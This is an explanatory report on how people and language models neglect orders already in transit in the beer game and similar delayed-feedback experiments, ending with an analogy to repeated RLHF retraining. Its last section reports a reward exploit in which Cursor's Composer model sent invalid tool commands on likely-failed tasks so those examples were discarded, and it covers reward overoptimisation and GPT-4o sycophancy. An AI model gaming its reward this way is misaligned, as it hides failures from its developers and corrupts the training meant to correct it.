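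A bias in the other direction is harder to remove. The supply line is made up of recent orders, so if something outside the formula, such as a growing worry about a teammate, makes a player order heavily for several weeks, the supply line and the new orders will both be large. The regression estimate then won't show that the player cut back for what was on order, even if the player did. Oliva and Gonçalves suspected this kind of reverse causality when they found that orders and supply lines rose together. An estimate near or below zero therefore doesn't prove that a player ignored the supply line.

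Dogan and Sterman's moving target is a partial check because it allows for one reason players might deliberately want more on order. Typical values of β stayed far below 1 when the rule included a moving target. With a fixed target, the median β among their 240 players was 0.16, and 83% of players had a β significantly below 1.

The exact value therefore depends on the method, but every method puts it far below full accounting. The cost estimates in *Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* are similarly robust, since three different ordering models gave consistent results. In its simulations, these errors also cost more when the chain had more human decision-makers, so replacing even some of them with a sound ordering rule should save money, whichever explanation of the errors is right.

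## Other delayed tasks, and whether practice helps

If a person running a whole system alone loses count of orders, coordination risk can't be the cause, because there are no teammates to distrust. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, had 49 people each run such a system in a computer game. They were MIT students of management and engineering, scientists and economists from several countries, and business executives, including some company presidents.

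Each player managed all the capital goods firms in an economy, which made the machinery and buildings that other firms needed for production. Every period, which represented two years, the player decided how much new production capacity to order. Orders normally arrived one period later but took longer when the factories were overloaded.

At the start, makers of consumer goods ordered 450 units a period. The capital-goods firms needed another 50 to replace the tenth of their own capacity that wore out each period, and their capacity of 500 covered both. In the third period, the makers of consumer goods raised their orders to 500 without warning and kept them there. The capital-goods firms' capacity then had to settle at about 556 units to fill those orders and replace the capacity that wore out. The score was the average gap between capacity and the output needed to meet demand, so lower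 was better.

| | Best possible play | Average player |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 19 | 591 |
| First peak of capacity (units) | 630 | 2,232 |
| Largest order in one period (units) | 260 | 629 |
| Smallest share of demand met | 62% | 48% |

One player scored 8,229, and without that trial the average falls to 432, which is still about 23 times the best possible score. The best individual score was 78. Only four players got the system back into balance within the game's 36 periods.

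The screen always showed every variable, including the supply line. Players could graph the whole game at any time and had no time limit. Missing information and time pressure are therefore poor explanations for the result, and distrust cannot explain it.

### Two mistakes in one game

Sterman fitted nearly the same ordering rule as in the beer game, and it accounted for 85% of the variation in players' orders. On average, players ordered 0.55 units for each unit of capacity they were short and cut the next order by 0.40 units for each unit already on order. The ratio of the second figure to the first gives a β of about 0.7, twice the beer game average. This is misleading because a few players reacted very strongly to the supply line (the largest cut was 4.44 units per unit on order), while in 27 of the 49 trials the reaction was zero or too small to tell from zero. Bakken's *Learning in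 Dynamic Simulation Games; Using Performance as a Measure* (1989) likewise links poor play to players' initial misperception of the supply line.

Players who reacted strongly to shortages and weakly to the supply line had the worst scores. Players also did worse when they overlooked how their own orders added to demand. Their firms made capital goods, so the players' orders for capacity went to those same firms. An order for 100 extra units of capacity added 100 units to the demand the player was trying to meet, and the capacity came only later. Many players were confused to find that ordering more made the shortage worse.

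One player had far too much capacity for over 30 years and sensibly ordered nothing. When capacity had fallen to 570, the player ordered 60 units to replace the capacity about to wear out. Those 60 units raised total demand to 560 just as capacity dropped to 510, and a second boom began.

To separate the two mistakes, Sterman simulated the game with the average player's ordering rule, and capacity went through the same big cycles. When he cut the link between the player's orders and demand, the same rule brought capacity smoothly to its new level. The average rule would suit a small firm whose orders don't affect its market, but it fails for someone managing the whole industry.

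The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much damage supply-line neglect does on its own. The estimates for individual players are better evidence, and they show that people neglect the supply line even when they play alone.

In Diehl's *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (1989), each decision changed both the stock and the disturbance that the player was trying to offset. Diehl varied the link between decisions and the disturbance. Performance got worse as this link became stronger, whether it worked for or against the player. Diehl could not show that the length of the delay in the link mattered.

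Later work showed more clearly that longer delays hurt performance. *Lessons from a long-term Beer Game dataset played by natural resource managers*, by Turner, Goodman and colleagues, summarizes a 2004 review of simulation-game research. That review includes Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) among the studies in which longer delays and stronger feedback both hurt performance. Some of the harm from longer delays is unavoidable, because even a perfect manager has to wait longer for the first delivery. The rest is what the theory predicts when people count only part of the supply line.

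### A test with no orders to place

Booth Sweeney and Sterman's factory exercise also removes ordering, since students only sketched production after weekly orders rose from 10,000 to 11,000. Production has to rise above orders for a time to replace the 4,000 units of inventory lost during the delay. Sterman reports that 44% of students drew production rising above orders, but 89% drew paths that violate conservation of material, with either no overshoot or one of the wrong size.

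The most common wrong answer shows production climbing to 11,000 a week and staying there while inventory recovers. Inventory can't recover that way, because the factory would be shipping everything it makes.

Some students had to draw the path of inventory as well as production. Booth Sweeney and Sterman expected this to help, because a student who draws inventory falling should see that something has to refill it. Only 23% of these students drew production rising above orders, compared with 63% of those who drew production alone. Many seem to have drawn the inventory they expected to see and never checked it against their production line.

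In the ordering games, a low β can come from forgetting, distrust or reacting in haste. The exercise has no partners and no running record to keep, so it tests an earlier step, whether people can work out how a stock changes when its inflow and outflow differ. Sterman reports the same failure in versions about greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, money in a bank account and water in a bath. A supply line is also a stock, with orders flowing in and deliveries flowing out, so people who can't follow the level of a bath will probably struggle to follow goods on order.

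A wrong drawing is still different from ordering too much. A manager who acted on the most common wrong answer would raise production to 11,000, leave inventory permanently 4,000 units short and never overshoot. The exercise supports the idea that people misunderstand stocks in general, but researchers can't use it to predict anyone's β.

### What practice changes

Most of these players had one attempt. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) gave 122 students five attempts. Most were MBA students, and all were taking a course in system dynamics, the field that grew out of Forrester's simulations.

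Each student launched a new product in a computer simulation and ran the firm for ten years, setting a price and a capacity target every quarter. Capacity moved towards its target with an average delay of four quarters. Sales grew quickly through word of mouth, then collapsed once most potential customers had bought the product, leaving only replacement sales. Paich and Sterman varied the strength of word of mouth and the life of the product from round to round. Students earned bonus points towards their grade in proportion to their profits.

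One student, who did better than average over all five rounds, kept a log of the first round in the hardest kind of market. With orders running far ahead of capacity, the student planned to build up to 500,000 units and vowed never to add more. The student then raised the plan to 1 million and 1.5 million, each time vowing "never to add again", and then to 5 million. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million a quarter. Capacity reached 3.7 million just as orders hit their lowest point, and the firm had lost $475 million by quarter 21.

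Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that targets half the market, projects recent growth forward, adds capacity when there is a backlog, and sets the price at cost plus 25%. The table compares the first and fifth rounds. Its last three rows give the percentage change in the capacity target for a 1% change in each signal.

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
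| Profit as a share of the rule's | 13% | 63% | – |
| Students who earned more than the rule | under 4% | 17% | – |
| Response to current demand | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Response to recent growth | −0.06 | 0.09 | 2.88 |
| Response to backlog relative to capacity | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Profits rose a great deal with practice, but mostly over the first four rounds, and average profits were no higher in the fifth. Students also became less responsive to current demand, because they had learned roughly how large the market would end up and built that much capacity early. This worked because the potential market was the same size every time, whereas in a real market the next product could sell ten times as much or a tenth as much.

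Practice did not measurably narrow the gap between easy and hard markets. With strong word of mouth and a long-lived product, students lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million. With weak word of mouth and a product that customers soon replaced, students made $605 million and the rule made $922 million.

There are two problems with using this experiment as evidence about the supply line. First, the students set a target and the software worked out what to order, so a student who left the target alone could not order the same capacity twice. A student could make that mistake only by raising the target again because earlier increases hadn't arrived yet, as the one with the log seems to have done. Second, Paich and Sterman chose the simple rule's responses to growth and backlog by searching for the values that earned the most over these same five markets, and someone who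 had never seen the markets could not have picked 2.88. The students' failure to cope better with hard markets doesn't depend on how the rule was tuned.

Sterman cites a similar result from outside business. In a 1978 experiment by Broadbent and Aston, people who managed a model of the British economy got better at controlling it with enough experience, but their explanations of how the economy worked barely changed.

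Everyday life offers better conditions for learning. Most people stop scalding themselves in their own shower, and most drinkers learn to allow for alcohol they have swallowed but not yet absorbed. In Sterman's account, a practised drinker drinks more slowly (a lower α) and allows for more of the unabsorbed alcohol (a higher β), though he offers this as an illustration, without measurements. He argues that drinkers learn because the effects come quickly, and the hangover is obvious and clearly their own doing. An investor in office buildings may wait years for the result, and can then blame the economy.

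People may even learn the wrong lesson from some experience. Sterman describes his two-year-old son asking for juice repeatedly while Sterman was pouring it. Ignoring the supply line did the boy no harm, because his father kept count and brought one cup, but a supplier who receives ten orders will send ten deliveries.

### Do people who work with delays do better?

Ranchers and farmers should be good candidates for testing whether practice helps, because they work with long delays. According to a textbook on farm prices that Turner and colleagues quote, producers need at least a year to change hog production, three years to change the supply of beef, and five to ten to grow more of a tree crop such as apples. Turner and colleagues collected results from ten years of beer games. Most were played by working managers in agriculture and conservation at a ranch-management institute in Texas. The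 rest were played at a South Dakota university, where about four in five players were undergraduates and the others were faculty members.

The researchers had records for 64 teams and checked the bookkeeping by running each team's orders through a computer model of the game. They dropped 20 teams whose reported costs didn't match the model's, which left 38 from Texas and 6 from South Dakota. The average team's costs were more than 23 times the benchmark, over twice the average multiple in the 1989 games.

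The Texas managers did no better than the South Dakota teams, and neither total costs nor the costs of any stage differed significantly. But the South Dakota teams cut their orders sooner once their stock had recovered, and in the later weeks their factories ordered up to 8 cases a week less than the Texas factories. Turner and colleagues suggest that older players stuck with the heavy ordering that had got them out of backlog. They cite research comparing people aged 18 to 23 with people aged 60 to 84, but many working managers would fall between those groups.

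Six teams are too few to rule out a real advantage for either side. The results also measure costs, not β, which Turner and colleagues have not estimated for their players. The best available estimate for professionals is the very low β of the logistics managers in Croson and Donohue's informal session. There is no sign in either group that experience with delays corrects the error.

The Texas data also weaken Sterman's argument that dropping games with bookkeeping errors left the 1989 experiment with better-than-average teams. In the Texas and South Dakota data, teams with faulty records had both good and bad results, with three in the best quarter and three in the worst.

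Experience could also work through markets driving out managers who order badly, but Sterman doubts that this happens quickly, since the cycles have persisted through decades of costly mistakes. People dismiss the last crash because they think the world has changed, and a cycle can outlast a manager's time in the job.

### Raising β or shrinking the swings

A remedy can raise β by getting people to count more of what they have ordered, or it can reduce the damage without changing β. The table shows how far the stock first overshoots its target in the shop that lost 12 units to a leak, for different managers and delivery times. All the managers know the delivery time and want the right number of units on order.

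| Manager | 1 earlier order still on its way | 3 earlier orders | 6 earlier orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, β = 0.34 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| Half the adjustment rate (α = 0.25, β = 0.34) | 0 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Twice the supply-line weight (α = 0.5, β = 0.68) | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Full count (α = 0.5, β = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortening the delay from three outstanding orders to one cuts the overshoot by more than 80%, even though the manager still ignores the same share of the outstanding orders. With three orders outstanding, ordering half as aggressively helps more than doubling β does, though the stock takes two weeks longer to return to target. If deliveries then slow down until six orders are outstanding, the cautious manager's overshoot more than triples. The manager with the higher β does better, and only a manager who counts every outstanding order is unaffected.

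Many of the gains in the beer game are similar to those from shorter delays and gentler ordering. Announcing the best policy, holding spare inventory and sharing stock figures all made orders steadier, but people still underweighted the supply line, with β far below 1. These gains are worth having, but they could shrink if deliveries slowed or a crisis made people order more aggressively.

Communication between players probably has a similar limit. At best, it removes uncertainty about what teammates will do, but most players in the capital-goods game failed to account for the supply line even though each played alone. Communication should help most by preventing hoarding, which suspicion encourages, and would raise β only if players also reminded each other of orders that had not yet arrived.

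Showing people the supply line has been a disappointing way to raise β. According to Sterman, players in many experiments ignored the supply line even though it was prominently displayed. He argues that people don't use a number unless they already think the delay matters. Participants in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) knew what made their task complex but could not cope with that complexity under either of the two formats tested. The 2004 review found that making a game's workings or information clearer helped somewhat in some studies and made no difference in others.

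Explaining the supply line to players may help more than displaying it, since players improved with advice in the experiment that Oliva and Gonçalves cite. General education seems to help less, judging by the people in these studies. The students in the product-launch game were taking a course on feedback and delay, and many of the capital-goods players knew economics or control theory. Turner and colleagues call for more such teaching, but their teams played at the start of a week-long class, so we can't tell from the games whether the class helped.

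Letting a fixed rule place the orders avoids the problem, because a formula that includes the supply line counts it every time. In the product-launch game, the simple rule earned more than the student in 87% of the rounds, and a rule with the same pricing that always aimed for exactly the capacity needed did so in 98%.

A fixed rule must still suit the system it controls. The average player's rule in the capital-goods game worked well for a small firm but produced huge cycles for a whole industry. A rule that counts the whole supply line must also use the right delivery time.

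## Language models as players of the beer game

Since at least 2024, researchers have used large language models, which are programs trained on text, to play all four roles in the beer game. In each week of the game, software sends each model a message with its stock, backlog and latest incoming order, and the model replies with the number of cases to order.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier programs, including one published in 2022, that learned to play the beer game through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A language model needs no such practice and can play as soon as it receives the instructions.

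The experiments test whether a model can manage the chain well and whether it can imitate human players accurately. A model that ordered 4 cases every week in the constant-demand game would manage the chain very well but imitate the students poorly.

*LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) adapts Croson and Donohue's design. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mixes ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the results change when the same game is repeated.

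| Study | Models | Runs per setup | Measure of swings | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A supply-chain model built on open models | Single figures reported | Variance ratio at each stage | Different attitudes to risk |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5 72B | Single figures reported | Ratio of standard deviations between neighbouring stages | Each other |
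| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 32 | Variance of orders | Students, a simple ordering rule, two reinforcement-learning players |
| Long and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 4 Maverick and a small Qwen model | 30 | Variance of orders between runs | Student teams |

In the basic version of each game, a model saw only its own position in the chain. In other versions, the researchers also showed it stock figures from other stages, or customer demand.

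### Managing the chain

Long and colleagues compared the models with student teams at Georgia Tech. The table shows average costs in a 20-week game. The students' median comes from the team results that Long and colleagues list.

| Player | Cost | With customer demand shown and a spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams, mean | $3,207 | – |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | – |
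| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | $728 | $652 |

The older models did much worse than the students. Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' average, but four teams that spent more than $4,700 raised that average considerably. Seven of the 11 teams spent less than GPT-5 mini's average. Long and colleagues had already excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was $208,920. GPT-5 mini therefore avoided the worst human results but did not clearly beat a typical team.

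The Qwen result is stronger, since only one student team did better, though it is less clear which model produced it. Long and colleagues credit Qwen-3 4B, which they describe as a reasoning model, but their detailed results list these costs under Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, an older model.

Average costs also hide large differences between runs. Over 25 weeks with identical demand, GPT-5 mini's average cost was $3,927, but its worst run cost $8,644. With the Qwen model, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew at each stage towards the factory and as the weeks went by. Long and colleagues call this growing inconsistency *agent bullwhip*. Orders still differed between runs when customers bought 4 cases every week. Having the model answer 10 or 100 times and taking the most common order didn't help.

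Long and colleagues found two remedies that did:

- **A spending limit.** They capped total spending at twice total customer demand. The Qwen model's average cost fell by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. A real firm would have to set the cap without knowing future demand.
- **Practice.** They trained the Qwen model on simulated games, reinforcing decisions that led to lower costs than the same decisions in parallel games. Average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, and the worst run from $2,847 to $1,353.

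Training a separate model for each stage made results worse than no training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference from their successful version to information about costs across the whole system. But the successful version also scored each player on its own later costs. Its four players shared one model, which learned from all of their experience, so the sharing may explain its success.

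Even $952 is probably far from the lowest possible cost. Sterman's tuned rule cost $204 in a longer game with the same charges and step in demand, although the delays and starting conditions may differ.

Jiang and colleagues found that teams made up entirely of reasoning models had lower costs than teams of ordinary ones. Average total cost was $487 for DeepSeek-R1 against $751 for DeepSeek-V3, and $567 for GPT-5 against $642 for GPT-4.1. But putting a single reasoning model in the role of wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that stage's cost and raised the total cost of the chain. A firm that tests its ordering software only on its own costs could therefore miss an increase in the chain's total cost.

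### Why large swings don't reveal the cause

In Wang and colleagues' design, only the retailer had information about how customer demand varied, so the other three models had to forecast. This reintroduced an operational cause of amplification that Croson and Donohue had removed.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models different attitudes to risk. When they asked the models to balance the cost of spare stock against the cost of running out, the variance of factory orders was 109 times the baseline, which appears to be customer demand. The ratio for Croson and Donohue's students was about 9. When each model could also see its supplier's stock, backlog and delivery time, the ratio fell to 6.3, close to the 5.4 for students who could see all the stock figures.

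Models told to put avoiding shortages first had a bullwhip ratio of 54,216. If the baseline is customer demand, this ratio implies that factory orders had a standard deviation of about 600 cases a week, although the factory could make only 20. But the researchers had defined this attitude as over-ordering to avoid running out, so the result is weak evidence of what the models would do unprompted.

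Zhao and colleagues use β for their amplification ratio, a ratio of standard deviations, and not for the supply-line weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest ratios, 19.2 and 28.6, and the highest average cost. Its skill at a simpler task, choosing how much to stock for a single day with nothing on order, didn't carry over to a game with delays. It had been the only model free of one common bias in that task.

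Giving the models more information about their partners reduced Qwen2.5 72B's ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model copying its partners. They attribute the swings in general to overestimated demand, but a ratio can't distinguish overestimating demand from ignoring goods on order.

Chen and colleagues' formula showed that forecasting alone can cause large swings among players with a β of 1. Long and colleagues' model adds a second source of swings for such players, a random error in each week's target. If the target is one case too high this week, the player orders one case too many now and one too few next week. The variance of the retailer's orders is therefore twice the variance of the error.

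The wholesaler treats the retailer's orders as demand, updates its forecast and adds its own errors. If deliveries take three weeks and each player gives the latest order a weight of 0.1 in its forecast, then by Long and colleagues' formula the variance of factory orders is at least 14 times that of the retailer's orders, even when customer demand never changes.

Agent bullwhip is even further from measuring β, because a player who ignored the supply line in the same way every time would cause large swings in each game but no differences between games with the same demand.

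### The one direct test

Jiang and colleagues tested for supply-line underweighting directly, with a regression like Croson and Donohue's. In all 24 combinations of models, seating and information, the models responded less to cases on order than to cases in stock (p < 0.001). A simple rule that follows recent demand and subtracts incoming shipments showed no such bias (p = 0.99), so the test doesn't find underweighting in every player.

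The result shows the direction of the error but not its size, because Jiang and colleagues report p-values but no value of β. Their test counts how many of the 128 players in each combination underweighted cases on order. About two-thirds of the players doing so would be enough for p < 0.001, and a player with a β of 0.9 counts the same as one with a β of 0. The result therefore can't be compared with the human averages of 0.34 or 0.13.

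Jiang and colleagues treat this bias as the main reason that one reasoning model can destabilize a chain. But the test gave the same result for teams that did well and teams that did badly, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Some of the neglect may also come from missing information. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a model could use only that week's message, which described its own position in terms of demand, stock, backlog and arriving deliveries. The message might leave out an order still waiting in the supplier's backlog. Long and colleagues' standard message reports only the last order placed and the last delivery received, with an optional line about the pipeline. Without that line, a model can't add up several weeks of outstanding orders.

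Long and colleagues found that showing models their inventory position or pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. People have also ignored a supply line that was displayed to them, but the models' failure could have a different cause.

### Imitating human players

Jiang and colleagues compared their models with students in Texas and Wisconsin who took part in a replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment. The table gives the variance of orders, and the p-values are from tests of whether sharing stock figures reduced it.

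| Players | Mean, stock hidden | Median, stock hidden | Median, stock shared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 | 11.1 | < 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 0.018 |
| Students, Texas | 8,434 | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 |
| Students, Wisconsin | 1,148 | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 |

The students' and models' medians are fairly similar, especially for the two ordinary models, but their means are very different because a few students placed enormous orders and the models did not. Avoiding such orders is an advantage in a manager but a serious gap in a stand-in for human players, since the hoarding experiments found that a minority of players caused the most extreme results.

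Jiang and colleagues see the models' consistent response to shared stock figures as an advantage, because it gives clearer results than human data. But the effect is uncertain in people, so a model that always shows it isn't an accurate copy of human players. The version with shared figures also changed the instructions, telling the models to use the information to make "globally optimal decisions", which could account for some of the improvement.

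In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) tested how well 11 models imitate people by giving them the tasks and instructions from nine published operations management experiments and generating as many responses as the human studies had. The models often reproduced the main findings, but only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the benefit of sharing inventory figures in the beer game. DeepSeek-V3 did not, although it showed the clearest effect in Jiang and colleagues' version, so the result depends on how researchers set up the game.

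Zhang and colleagues counted a finding as reproduced only if its p-value was below 0.01. Neither group of students in the table would have met that threshold, so a model's failure to meet it is weak evidence that the model plays differently from people.

Their comparison of the full spread of responses is more informative. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move to match another. Models in the experiments often got the direction of an effect right but the spread of answers wrong. Adjusting how randomly a model chooses its words narrowed the gap fairly reliably. Asking it to reason step by step helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Good imitation in these tests doesn't show that a model weighs the supply line as people do, because the beer game test concerned only the effect of shared information.

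### Newer models

Newer systems have replaced many of the models in these experiments. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, more than a year after GPT-5, and Axios reported in April 2026 that Meta had introduced Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. Zhang and colleagues excluded reasoning models, so their results provide little evidence about current systems.

Reasoning models had lower costs than ordinary models in Jiang and colleagues' games, and newer models may well do better still. However, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 still gave too little weight to goods on order. Without estimates of β for each model, there is no way to tell whether this underweighting shrank between the ordinary and the reasoning models, so there is no trend to extend to later models.

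## Reward-model retraining as a delayed correction loop

Developers training a language model manage a stock, as the models did in the beer game tests. Their stock is the amount of some unwanted behaviour, such as flattery, that remains in the model. They correct it repeatedly, and each correction takes time to have a visible effect. No published experiment appears to have measured whether developers undercount corrections already under way, so applying the supply-chain findings to them is an inference from the similarity of the two tasks.

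### What a reward model does and how it goes wrong

Developers commonly turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. First, they train the model on examples of good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people choose the ones they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model, now called the *policy*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from its starting version.

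The standard formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 1.4 predicts that people choose A about 80% of the time.

A *reward exploit* is a way for the policy to earn high rewards without doing what people wanted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes one at Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool and trains its Composer model on users' reactions. Cursor used to discard training examples in which Composer had sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

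Exploits are a particular risk late in training because the reward model learned from the answers of an earlier version of the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that training moves the policy away from those answers, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the early answers mostly earned low scores, which leaves the reward model least reliable at high scores.

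Developers therefore repeat the process. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, proposed collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, mixing them with the old ones, and training new reward models and policies on the combined data. The paper's crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed set of comparisons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of commercial systems rarely stop after one pass.

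### The pipeline in the loop

When a team notices that a model flatters its users, it collects examples that favor plainer answers, retrains the reward model, trains the policy against it, tests the new policy and releases it. Until the release, users still have the old model, so anyone reading their complaints sees the whole problem even though a correction is under way.

| Supply chain | Repeated retraining |
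|---|---|
| Stock | Measured misbehaviour in the current model |
| Target | The level the developers would accept |
| Order | A fix, such as new examples or a changed reward |
| Supply line | Every fix begun but not yet visible in the model being measured |
| Adjustment rate (α) | The share of the remaining gap that each fix aims to remove |
| Supply-line weight (β) | The share of the pending fixes that the team allows for when planning the next one |

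Published accounts describe loops that take from hours to months. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic's researchers typically ran the loop weekly, giving each new model to crowdworkers whose choices became new training data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a slower loop for ChatGPT, with five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its May 2024 launch, or one every two to three months.

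Cursor's loop is much faster. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported that Cursor could collect users' reactions, adjust the model, test it and release it in about five hours. They say they keep the loop short partly because training on data from an older version of the model would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Noticing a fault and tracing its cause can take longer than retraining. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* dates the first signs of an odd verbal habit in OpenAI's models to November 2025. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI shut off the feature responsible in March 2026.

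Overshoot depends less on how long each retraining round takes than on how many fixes a team starts before it can see the effect of the first. A team that finishes each round before planning the next has no pending fixes to forget, however long the round takes. Anthropic's weekly rounds and Cursor's five-hour cycle may both have worked this way, since each collected data from the newest model. The published accounts include how often developers released models but seldom how many fixes overlapped, and the analogy to the bullwhip effect depends on that number.

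### Twenty points of flattery

Suppose a model's flattery score is 20 points above target. Every week the team measures the model and starts a fix meant to remove half the measured gap. Each fix takes three weeks to show up, so the first week's fix appears in the fourth week's measurement. The effects of the fixes add up. The table compares a team that ignores its pending fixes (β = 0) with one that subtracts all their expected effects from the gap before sizing a new one (β = 1).

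| Week | Gap, pending fixes ignored | Fix | Gap, pending fixes counted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −10 | −5 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | −15 | −7.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The forgetful team orders 35 points of correction for a 20-point problem. In week 5 the model is on target and the team does nothing, but another 15 points are already on the way. By week 7 the model is 15 points too cold. The team then starts making it warmer, again ignoring pending corrections, and by week 13 the model is 11 points too flattering.

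These swings shrink, but in this simple model they would grow if the team removed more than 62% of the gap each time. That is the limit when two earlier fixes have not yet taken effect. In reality, flattery scores have a floor and a ceiling, and people would probably intervene.

Players in the beer game can't place negative orders, but developers can push a model back as hard as they like. This lets them recover from an overshoot more quickly, but it can also cause a second one.

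### Several fixes for one flaw

Developers can also respond to a single flaw with several fixes at once. After withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change training and system prompts (standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), add guardrails, and broaden its evaluations.

If three teams each see the 20-point gap and remove half of it, the combined correction is 30 points and the model ends up 10 points too cold. This can happen in a single release, even if each team keeps perfect records of its own work, like the developers who each build 300 flats in a city that needs 1,000.

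This error could arise in the process OpenAI describes. OpenAI says its developers often test many small adjustments independently, then combine them into one updated model. An adjustment that looks right when tested against the old model can be too much when combined with the others. OpenAI also evaluates the combined model before launch, so it has a chance to catch the excess. It has not described teams losing track of one another's fixes in its published accounts.

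Pending fixes are also harder to add up than cases of beer. One may be a batch of examples, another a changed reward weight and a third a line in the system prompt, and nobody knows in advance how large their effects will be. If every fix turns out twice as strong as expected, a team that counted its pending fixes at the expected strength still overshoots by 15 points, while a team that ignored them overshoots by 40.

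### When a new fix replaces the old one

Every case a shop orders eventually reaches the shelf, but a new reward model may replace the old one entirely. Suppose each version adds one fix to the current model and replaces whatever else the team was preparing. The versions measured in weeks 4, 5 and 6 then each contain a single 10-point fix, and the gap goes 20, 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 5, and so on. A team that forgets its pending fixes then wastes work but never overshoots.

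Whether fixes accumulate depends on what developers carry from one round to the next. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that resets the reward model and the policy to their original states each round, then trains them on all the comparisons gathered so far. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta kept using the first 1.5 million comparisons throughout the Llama 2 process.

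More data doesn't necessarily mean more correction. Suppose a reward model has learned from 1,000 comparisons between a flattering answer and a plain one, and the plain answer won 400 of them. Careful judges would choose the plain answer 60% of the time. If the team adds 500 comparisons by careful judges, the plain answer's share rises to 47%. Two more such batches raise it to 52%, but it can't exceed 60% however many the team adds.

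If the team instead picks 500 examples in which the plain answer always wins, one batch raises the share to exactly 60%. Three batches raise it to 76%, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the plain answer a score lead of 1.15 instead of the intended 0.41. In this simplified case, pending data cause an overshoot only if the team chose them to push the model in one direction. Changes to reward weights and system prompts also push the model in one direction.

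Wolf and colleagues came closest to directly testing repeated retraining. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, and the policy and reward models they trained were far smaller. In each of four rounds, the large model judged the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model on those judgements and trained the policy against it.

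Each round of retraining brought the reward models closer to the judge, though the gains faded after three rounds. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest batch. Restarting the policy each round from the version trained only on example answers was the most reliable choice. A policy continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round, and its average score from the judge never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

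That result fits the idea that problems last longer when corrections build on one another. It isn't evidence of supply-line underweighting, both because each round finished before the next began, so no corrections were pending, and because no person decided how large a correction to make.

### Tests, rollbacks and conversation

Unlike an overstocked shop, which can't send its beer back, developers can withhold a model that fails its tests, or return to an earlier version if they discover the problem later. OpenAI's full rollback of the GPT-4o update took about 24 hours. In the flattery example, a team that had kept the model from week 5 could go back to it.

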